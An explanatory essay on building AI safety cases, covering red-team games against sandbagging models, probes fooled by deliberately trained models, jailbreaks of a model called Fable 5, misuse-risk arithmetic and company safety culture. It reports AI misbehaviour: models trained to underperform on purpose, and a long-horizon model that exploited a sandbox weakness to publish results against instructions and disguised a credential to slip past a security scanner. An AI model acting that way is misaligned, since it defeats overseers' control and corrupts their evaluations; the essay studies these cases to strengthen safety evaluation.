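Training helped the blue team identify this sandbagger, whose scores jumped after it was trained on one correct answer. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but it lost confidence in its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger. It finished with two correct out of five, slightly below the average for coin flips. The team had run out of time to try training the other sandbagger on the one task where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that doing so would probably have exposed it.

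The game also reveals an assumption in the formula for p and d, which is that the searchers never report a fault that isn't there. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, because a judge can read the harmful answer. A suspicion of sandbagging is much harder to confirm. If the searchers wrongly flag a share f of the sound models, the probability that an unflagged model is faulty becomes:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

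With p at 30% and both d and f at 50%, the probability is still 30%, so a clean result from such a team provides no evidence. The blue team did worse in its first phase. It flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model it cleared was the other sandbagger.

These numbers are too small to give a reliable detection rate. Taylor and colleagues tested ten models across both games, with one blue team, and say they cannot offer statistical guarantees. They also trained the sandbaggers directly, as a malicious developer might. A model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it might be easier to catch, for example if it wrote out its strategy in its reasoning, or harder to catch if it resisted attempts to bring out its abilities. The game is still a good reason for a developer not to assume that a few skilled people would notice sandbagging within a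 few weeks.

### Using a red team to test a detector

A developer can also use a red team's result to support a positive argument, instead of using the argument to support the result as in a bounty. Suppose a developer claims that a detector can identify when a model is hiding something from the model's internal activity. AISI suggests supporting the claim that such a detector is accurate by having a red team build models meant to fool it. If a capable team tries hard and fails, the developer has a reason to trust the detector.

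Taylor and colleagues' game did this for probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. A probe for deception correctly reacted to one of the sandbaggers on many tasks. But the red team had noticed earlier that probes sometimes react to double negatives, so it trained two models to overuse double negatives, which caused false alarms. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, although doing so would have improved its answers somewhat.

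The rules barred the red team from training a model directly against the probes, which earlier research had shown was possible. A developer could therefore cite the game as evidence that probes contain useful information about sandbagging, but not as evidence that they would work on a model trained to evade them.

Training on a correct answer worked better in the game. A single example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also raised the scores of some harmless ones. This makes the training unreliable for detecting sandbagging but useful for stopping it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for the latter. They caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

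### When the red team succeeds

After a red team breaks a safeguard, the developer has to judge how serious the flaw is, repair it and test again. The judgement can be contentious. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed publicly to have broken its safeguards. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic rejected the claim on the grounds that Fable 5 had not produced some of the researcher's examples and that the rest contained only general information already public.

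Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could learn of it. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released the first version of a shared framework. For a safety case, developers should define a serious flaw before the red team starts searching, because otherwise they can choose a definition that excludes whatever it finds.

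Three days after Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, since less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The bypass did not contradict the bounty results, because it was not universal. But the government considered it serious enough to act on, so a finding of "no universal jailbreak" was too narrow for some readers of the results.

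Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Access resumed on 1 July.

The 99% figure shows that the repair works against that technique, but it is weak evidence about others, because a developer can block one attack and leave the underlying weakness in place. Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in the previous generation of classifiers and changed the design instead of blocking individual attacks. In the new design, a classifier reads each answer together with the question. They then gave this design to red teamers who were free to look for any weakness.

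The weakness may also be outside the part being tested. In the first bounty round, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to the software around the classifiers, which let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier flagged the output. Improving the classifiers would not have fixed this, and retesting them alone would not have revealed it.

A discovered flaw is also evidence that there are others. Suppose the developer in the running example had thought its safeguards equally likely to be well built, with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, or badly built, with a 50% chance, which averages to the 30% it started with. If the red team had then found a flaw, the chance that the safeguards were badly built would have risen from 50% to 83%. Suppose also that a repair removes only the flaw found, and that a further flaw is as likely as the first one was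 in safeguards of the same quality. The probability of another serious flaw would then be 43%, up from 30% before the first search. A new search with d at 90% that found nothing would lower it to 7.1%, still above the 4.1% the developer can claim when the first search finds nothing.

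## How does evidence about the deployment setting enter the argument?

A flaw in a model or its safeguards causes harm only if someone exploits the flaw or relies on the flawed model or safeguard, and nothing else stops the harm. The same model can therefore be safe in one setting and unsafe in another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model suggests the wrong dose of a drug once in 1,000 times, and that a hospital asks it for 10,000 dose suggestions a month. If a pharmacist checks every suggestion and catches 99% of the errors, about one wrong dose reaches a patient every ten months. If a clinic sends the same suggestions straight to patients at home, about ten wrong doses reach patients every month. Testing the model alone would give the same result for both settings.

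A safety case therefore needs evidence on at least five facts about the setting:

- who has access to the model, and what they want from it;
- which tools the model has, since a model that can run code or place orders can act without a person carrying out its advice;
- how people or software catch its errors, and how quickly;
- how much harm an error does, and whether anyone can reverse it;
- which defences exist outside the company, such as a bank's fraud checks or a health service's ability to contain an outbreak.

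Evidence on these facts has to come from real conditions. A pharmacist who catches 99% of errors in a short trial may catch fewer in a busy month. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists reasons to expect this: people tire of alerts, work under time pressure, come to trust automated suggestions, and may receive more output than they can review. If the pharmacist's rate fell to 90%, one wrong dose would reach a patient every month.

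The reviewers found that Google DeepMind's scheming case left most of these facts open. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. That could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose work includes maintaining Android, Chrome and Gmail. The reviewers could not judge whether the evidence was strong enough without knowing which.

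### Evaluating more than the model

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its components. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system. The systemic impact layer covers the system's effects on society, the economy and the environment.

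Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model makes false statements. Whether people believe these statements depends on who reads them and whether the product labels them as AI-generated, so researchers have to study users. Whether public trust in the news suffers depends on other institutions, such as fact-checkers. For a biology model, the corresponding questions are whether it can describe a laboratory procedure, whether a novice can carry out the procedure with its help, and how many people would try to misuse it.

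Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most were in the capability layer, while evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. The survey is too old to show today's proportions. Systemic effects are still the hardest to study before release, because some appear only when many people use a system. Until then, a developer has to rely on forecasts or on experience with similar technologies.

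### Connecting social and technical claims

Results from different layers have to support one another somewhere in the argument. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a structure for this in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They weigh safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, connect social claims to technical ones, and build on established safety engineering.

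The top layer is an ethical argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. The next layer is a system argument that the developer has controlled the hazards of a particular use. The bottom layer is a model argument that the model meets the requirements set for it in the system argument.

Researchers at the University of York illustrate the connection with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients may need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, but a sudden change of dose can harm them. The researchers turned this hazard into a numerical limit on the change between doses. They then retrained the model with the relative change in dose as an input and a penalty for exceeding the limit.

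The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases and the retrained model in 8%, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. A reviewer can trace these figures to the hazard and ask what the hospital will do about the large changes the retrained model still recommends. The figures do not show whether patients would do better, because the comparison used past cases.

Evidence about the setting also has to reflect how people actually work there, not just the written rules. Habli and colleagues describe an intensive care unit where the rules require a written prescription before a nurse gives an infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and write the prescription later. An AI system that required the prescription first would follow the rules but could delay urgent treatment.

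This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because its developer may not know all its uses. Habli and colleagues criticise frontier safety cases for examining capabilities in isolation from any setting, but accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are a concern everywhere. The developer probably needs some claims that hold in every setting and others that hold only if customers meet stated conditions.

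### From a red team's effort to an estimate of risk

A developer cannot estimate how many attacks to expect solely from the fact that a red team needed 30 hours to break a safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get from the red-team result to that estimate. Its hypothetical developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

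The estimate takes six steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. Red teamers try to get answers to these requests. The developer records how many requests each of them fulfils over time.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. Real bans would keep interrupting the red team, so the developer only tells its members when they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
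4. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time, both without the model and with an unrestricted version of it.
5. The developer adjusts the estimate for the unrestricted version to account for the time novices lose to the safeguards.
6. The developer multiplies the average chance of success by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

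For example, if a red teamer spends 20 hours evading the filters and would have lost three accounts that each take 10 hours to replace, the total is 50 hours.

The adjustment in step 5 uses a simple equation. If a novice would have worked for time t with the unrestricted model, and evading the safeguards takes an extra time E, then:

P(success with safeguards after t + E) = P(success with the unrestricted model after t)

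The following numbers are invented and separate from the running example. Suppose evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work. A novice who spends six months with the safeguarded model then gets as far as one who spends three months with the unrestricted model. The table uses an assumed 0.1% chance of success for a novice who spends six weeks with the unrestricted model.

| Time the novice spends | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with the unrestricted model | Success with safeguards |
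|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.08% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.008 without the model and 0.041 with the safeguarded model. The model therefore adds 0.033 expected successful attacks a year, or about one every 30 years. Without safeguards, it would add 0.132 a year, or one every seven or eight years. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, the safeguards would reduce the expected deaths the model adds from 132 to 33 a year.

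If evasion instead took three times as long as the rest of the work, a novice who spent 12 months would have the same 0.5% chance as someone without the model. The model would then add almost no risk, even though a patient attacker could still get past its safeguards.

### Which inputs are measured?

Only some of the inputs come from measurement:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the filters | Measured by the red team |
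| Time lost to bans | Measured by a separate team; experts adjust for illegal methods the team cannot use |
| Success with the unrestricted model | Estimated by experts from capability tests |
| Number of harmful requests a novice makes per day | Estimated by experts from capability tests |
| Success without the model | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| Time novices are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
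| Damage per successful attack | Expert judgement |

The guesses can easily matter more than the measurements. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the added risk would be ten times as high, and red teaming would not reveal this. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution could raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

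They also admit that some of the model's assumptions are false. One is that attempts are independent and fixed in number, although a bypass published online could help many attackers at once and encourage others to try. Another is that the AI affects risk only by saving novices time, which would be false if the AI helped someone plan a deadlier attack. The approach is even harder to use when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because the safeguards then have little time to slow an attacker down.

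Defences outside the company fit into the same calculation. A better response to an attack reduces the damage each successful attack does, and stronger protection of likely targets reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. In the example, halving the damage would cut the added risk from 33 expected deaths a year to about 16.

The result is the risk the model adds, which depends on what attackers could use instead. If another company already offered equally useful help without safeguards, the new model might add little risk even though the total risk was already high. A reviewer therefore needs to see the total risk as well as the added risk.

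### How much does a model help a novice in a laboratory?

An experiment can replace some of the expert judgement about how likely people are to succeed with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

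Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. Before the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models. Nobody taught them the laboratory work, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

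The five tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, so there was no sign that the models helped people do so.

The results on individual tasks were slightly different. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

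The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. A safety case can cite it as evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but not as proof that they gave no benefit.

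In the invented table above, the unrestricted model made success about 17 times as likely. If the true factor were 1.4, the model would add about 0.003 attacks a year without safeguards, instead of 0.132. If it were 2.6, the model would add about 0.013. The comparison is rough because the trial's estimate applies to a typical laboratory task, not a complete attack, but it shows how much a developer's risk estimate can change when evidence from people replaces a guess.

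In computer-based tests, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible because a model can explain a procedure well without teaching someone the manual skills it requires. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer who inferred laboratory success from computer-based tests could overestimate the risk.

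The trial's result may not hold for later models. Participants received GPT-5 only in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, but Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. People may also become better at using AI. On the other hand, the laboratory was fully equipped and the organisers supplied the materials, so participants avoided obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. The developer of a 2026 model would need to repeat the trial or explain why improvements since then do not matter.

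### Failures that appeared only in use

A developer can also learn about the setting by letting a small group use a model under close monitoring. OpenAI did this with a model designed to work on its own for long periods, as described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model behaved in ways that OpenAI had not caught in its tests before deployment, and the company paused access.

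In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results to a public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent such access, and then published its work. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. A test that stopped after a few minutes would probably have missed this behaviour.

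In another case, the model disguised a login credential so a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would approve. It built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and turned the observed failures into new tests.

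OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access. Like the tests of the repaired Fable 5 classifier, the replay provides little evidence about new problems. It was also an imperfect test of the old ones, because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

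OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. That is reassuring only if the company would have noticed a failure. It might not have, since it took a week to discover that agents in one of its tests had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack.

### Updating a safety case after release

A safety case written before release describes the deployment setting as the developer imagines it. A dynamic safety case changes as evidence about real use arrives. Denney and colleagues first presented the idea, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) explains that dynamic cases are needed because a fixed case may become incorrect or obsolete while the system is operating.

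To update a case, the developer first connects each important assumption to a measurable indicator. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems, requires such indicators. For a chatbot, one indicator could be how often a harmful answer gets past the filter. The developer also sets a limit in advance and decides what to do if the indicator exceeds it.

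Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine the new data with the original estimate. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, a 2024 paper with an aviation example, revises a system's risk assessment from safety measurements taken during operation. For a chatbot, suppose a developer expects one harmful answer per million conversations and gives this estimate the same weight as 2 million conversations with two harmful answers. In the first month, reviewers find 12 harmful answers in 3 million conversations. The new estimate is:

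(2 + 12) / (2 + 3) = 2.8 harmful answers per million conversations

If the developer had set a limit of two per million, it would now have to act. If the reviewers find only half of the harmful answers, the 3 million conversations count as only 1.5 million, and the estimate rises to 14/3.5, or four per million.

The same method is of little use for counting severe attacks. Suppose the developer thinks the annual probability of an attack is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A year without an attack would change the odds between the two by less than 1%. The developer therefore needs earlier warning signs, such as a drop in the time it takes to evade the safeguards.

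Clymer and colleagues' misuse case includes evidence gathered during deployment. After release, the red team keeps looking for new ways around the safeguards on social media and black markets, as attackers would. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example parameters, a new method makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so responding within one month is soon enough. This depends on attacks taking a long time to prepare. If someone could use the new method to cause serious harm within days, the developer would respond too late.

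When a model is updated, data about the old version may not apply to the new one. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing each version with its predecessor, recording when each piece of evidence was produced and which version it concerns, and keeping the ability to return to an earlier version. Otherwise, a safety case could continue to rely on months of good results from a version that has since been replaced.

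### The setting in the running example

The developer of the biology model assumes that people can reach it only through a monitored service, that the model cannot order laboratory materials, and that companies selling synthetic DNA check orders. It also assumes that most attackers are novices who lose time when the developer bans them. A small trial release supports the assumptions about ordinary customers, but not those about attackers.

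The developer reviews 20 earlier releases and updates. In one, real use differed from the assumed setting in a way that mattered for safety, so the developer estimates the probability of such a mismatch at 5%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the 5% also relies on the developer's judgement that this release resembles the earlier ones.

Like the developer's earlier figures, the 5% is not the probability of an attack, since an unexpected group of customers might be harmless. It also leaves out the chance that the company itself fails to run the safeguards as it tested them. The developer has to estimate that chance from evidence about the organisation.

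## Why does the organisation behind a model count as evidence?

Tests and red teams examine a safeguard as it was at the time, with one version of the filter, one strictness setting and a certain number of people reading its alerts. The company can change any of these the next day. A safety case that relies on the safeguard must therefore also show that the company runs it as tested, and only evidence about the company's conduct can support that.

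Lapses in operation can matter more than the quality of the safeguard. Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and the model without the filter answers all of them. If engineers leave the filter off for 1% of the year, less than four days in total, the overall failure rate is:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011

That is about 1 in 90, eleven times the rate in the tests. A filter ten times as good would only lower it to about 1 in 100. The calculation also assumes that harmful requests arrive evenly through the year. Attackers who noticed the gap would send more of them while the filter was off.

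The organisation also affects whether bad results reach the people who decide. In the running example, the red team had a 90% chance of finding a serious flaw if one existed and found none, which left a 4.1% probability that one exists. Suppose one in five such findings never reached the decision-makers, because a manager dismissed it or an employee was afraid of delaying the launch. The chance that the team would find a flaw and the decision-makers would hear about it would be only 72%, and a clean report would leave a 10.7% probability of a flaw. The developer in the example can keep the 4.1% estimate because its red team reports directly to an outside reviewer.

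Even a test result that reaches decision-makers improves safety only if they act on it. If a company finds a flaw, records it accurately and launches anyway, the product is unsafe despite good testing.

### What would show that a company has a good safety culture?

"The company has a good safety culture" is too vague for a reviewer to judge true or false. A developer can replace it with narrower claims:

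| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are on wherever the safety case says they are | Automatic logs of settings; checks of the live service at random times | Gaps in the logs; undocumented exemptions for customers |
| Staff answer alerts in time | Records of response times; unannounced drills | Backlogs; alerts that staff closed without reading; outsiders who notice an incident first |
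| Staff can object without penalty | Objections that changed a decision; anonymous surveys | Contracts that punish criticism; objectors who lost pay or responsibilities |
| Someone independent of the launch team can stop a release | Written authority; a case in which that person used it | Overruled objections; a bonus that depends on launching |
| The company records and discloses incidents | A dated log that names a person responsible for each repair | Incidents that become public through victims or leaks |

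The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its example indicators include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These mostly concern objections and independence, so a company could do well on all of them and still forget to switch a filter back on.

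The easiest claim to measure is that the safeguards are on. If a program sends a harmless test request at 300 random times during the year and the filter responds every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the filter was off for at most 1% of the year. That is still too much in the example above. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1% and the overall failure rate falls to about 1 in 500. The checks are easy to run, but they cover only the service they sample, so they would miss a large customer whose account bypasses the filter.

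A written procedure is initial evidence that a company will handle alerts well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets Californian and European rules, describes a plan for triaging, investigating and escalating possible incidents. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The framework's section on incidents sets no deadline for looking at a warning, so a reviewer would need the actual response times. OpenAI's week-long delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents is stronger evidence about whether staff answer alerts in time than the description of the plan, although OpenAI may have become faster since.

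It is harder to establish whether staff can object without penalty, because people who are afraid to object are also afraid to say so. Habli and colleagues point out that people who don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system's decisions cannot oversee it properly. The same applies to employees who don't feel safe disagreeing with a launch.

OpenAI's history includes strong evidence against this claim. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI and his AGI readiness* (2024) recounts that, since at least 2019, the company had required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which was often most of their total pay. The practice became public only because one employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told a journalist. While it lasted, silence from former employees was almost no evidence about safety at OpenAI.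 In the terms used for red teams, d was close to zero, since few people who knew of a problem could afford to mention it.

In a more recent case, OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety team in autumn 2026. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* (2026), the company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. That explanation could come from a company enforcing its security rules fairly or from one getting rid of critics. Unless an outside investigator checks whether OpenAI treated similar violations by other employees consistently, the dismissals are weak evidence either way.

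A cancelled release is the best evidence that somebody in an organisation can stop one. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Voice of Sikkim reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, so doing it is stronger evidence than promising to do it if necessary. The cancellation shows that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. But the leadership may have agreed with the decision, in which case it does not show that a safety team could stop a launch the leadership wanted.

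Buhl and colleagues describe a procedure that separates these roles. Whoever writes a safety case sends it to a red team, which either returns it with criticism or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Safety engineers use the term "risk owner" for the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and Feakins and colleagues note that this person can also demand more work to reduce it. A reviewer should check what else the risk owner is responsible for, because someone who also has to meet a launch date has a reason to accept more risk.

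Disclosure can make a careful company look bad. If one company records nine of its 10 incidents in a year and another records six of its 30, the first looks worse. A reviewer therefore needs to estimate how many incidents each company misses before comparing totals. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, a running list of dangers that a company has to deal with, linked to a system that assigns the necessary actions. A reviewer can compare this log with incidents that outsiders discovered. If outsiders keep finding incidents that are not in the log, the company is probably missing many more.

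### A resignation as evidence

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the writing of the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is too risky to release. He resigned in the autumn of 2026, and his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in *The Atlantic* on 3 October.

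He mainly criticises "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding problems and strengthening the safeguards. He argues that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. He wants frontier companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

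OpenAI did not accept the general charge. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a spokesperson said the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was improving security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators, and strengthening its real-time monitoring.

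The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI has paused training and held back a model, as the spokesperson said. But pausing after an incident also fits Robinson's description of a company that finds a problem and then responds. To answer him, OpenAI would need to show how often it had prevented problems. It could also publish how many of its safety staff come from aviation, nuclear power or similar industries, which would settle his most specific claim.

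Other current and former OpenAI employees were divided. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 no longer were. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but that releasing a product with known flaws often speeds up only the release. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success. Roon argued that if the industry has now learned that going much further is too dangerous, it learned this through iterative deployment.

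Brundage's distinction is useful for a safety case because a reviewer can check it against the company's records. If they show that the company knew about a flaw before the launch, it did not need the launch to discover the flaw, and the safety case should explain why the flaw was acceptable.

Robinson's resignation carries more weight than an outside critic's objections because he knew the safety reports from the inside and gave up his job. But he is one person, satisfied employees rarely write essays saying so, and he acknowledges hiring a public relations firm, though he says the decision to speak out was his own. Resignations also happen at companies with a better reputation for safety. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February with a warning that "the world is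 in peril". He did not say exactly why he left, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company operates its safeguards carelessly, and that a public resignation of this kind is twice as likely at a careless company as at a careful one. After the resignation, the chance rises to about 33%. That is a good reason to ask for logs and response times, but not enough to conclude that the company is careless without them.

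### Does the organisation matter less as models improve?

Researchers disagree about where organisational evidence belongs. Feakins and colleagues criticise a paper from the UK institute, *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), for implying that arguments about organisational and training culture are relevant only to "low-capability systems". They find it more plausible that the more capable a system is, and the less anyone understands its workings, the more its safety depends on the people who run it.

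Feakins and colleagues may be reading too much into Hilton and colleagues' paper. AISI's summary of the paper doesn't limit organisational arguments in this way. In November 2024, AISI wrote that a full safety case for a current system might argue that the company has an appropriate safety culture and that relevant staff have the right knowledge and training. It left more capable systems to later research, but didn't suggest that culture would stop being relevant to them. That post introduced the cyberattack template, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which Hilton and all three co-authors helped to write. A few months earlier, in a post about models more advanced than any that then existed, AISI had listed the organisation within the AI company among the evidence it expected. At most, Feakins and colleagues have found an implication in one paper that doesn't fit AISI's other statements.

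Feakins and colleagues are right about today's frontier models. The company's conduct matters little until an inability argument fails, after which the safety case depends on that conduct.

However, good conduct may not be enough to make very advanced systems safe, which is a reason to rely less on organisational arguments for them. Suppose a model's safeguards have a 5% chance of failing even if staff operate them perfectly, and there is a 10% chance that staff do not. If these are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 14.5%, and perfect operation would cut it to 5%. Now suppose the model is so capable that the safeguards have a 60% chance of failing even when operated perfectly. Perfect operation would then only cut the total from 64% to 60%. A careful organisation is still necessary here, but a safety case that relied mainly on the organisation would be poor.

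Robinson wants companies to use safety expertise from other industries, and new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI's culture needs to change, but thinks that even the culture Robinson describes would not be enough for superintelligence. Lessons from airports and reactors can make staff mistakes less likely, but staff can't use them to determine whether a model that seems well behaved really is.

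### Can a company stage the evidence?

A sceptic can object that organisational evidence is weak. Policies are easy to write, managers can prepare for an announced inspection, and employees know which survey answers their employer would like. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to conclude. The Ministry of Defence likewise ranks indirect grounds such as staff competence last.

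The objection is a good one against some of this evidence, such as a written safety policy. The company in the earlier example had a 20% chance of being careless. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones have such a policy, learning that the company has one lowers that chance only to about 19%. Random checks are much harder to fake. A careless company that left its filter off 5% of the time would have about a 1 in 5 million chance of passing 300 of them. Organisational evidence can therefore be very weak or very strong, depending on how likely a careless company would be to produce the same evidence.

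Computer security already has a way to check whether a company does what it has written down. OpenAI's governance framework states that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support the company's information security and privacy programme. In these audits, an outside firm examines whether a company's controls are suitably designed and whether they worked over a period, often several months. An auditor could examine safety filters and alert queues in the same way. A SOC 2 audit of the company doesn't automatically cover them, since a control that protects customer data may have nothing to do with whether a filter catches dangerous biology questions.

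Good measurements can become less reliable once a company knows that reviewers use them. If managers reward short response times, staff can close alerts without reading them. To guard against this, a reviewer can secretly plant alerts that require a particular action, much as a developer plants flaws to test a red team, and check whether staff take it. Surveys are harder to protect, so they are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. Employees who are afraid to object may not say so if they doubt that the survey is anonymous.

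Actions that cost a company money are also hard to fake. Delaying a launch or suspending a training run loses revenue or time, which an insincere company would avoid if it could. Some of these actions serve the company's interests anyway, for example if a government was about to intervene, so a reviewer learns more when the company stopped before anyone outside knew of the problem.

A safety case depends on the premise that the company operates its safeguards as tested. If the case leaves out organisational evidence and sticks to tests of the model, as sceptics sometimes conclude it should, the premise goes unstated and the reader in effect has to assume that it is certain. It is better to give a rough estimate of the premise's probability, even with wide uncertainty.

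### The company in the running example

The developer of the biology model has logs of its filter settings and runs random checks of the live service. Its alert team passed two unannounced drills. Its head of safety does not report to the launch team and once delayed a release by three weeks.

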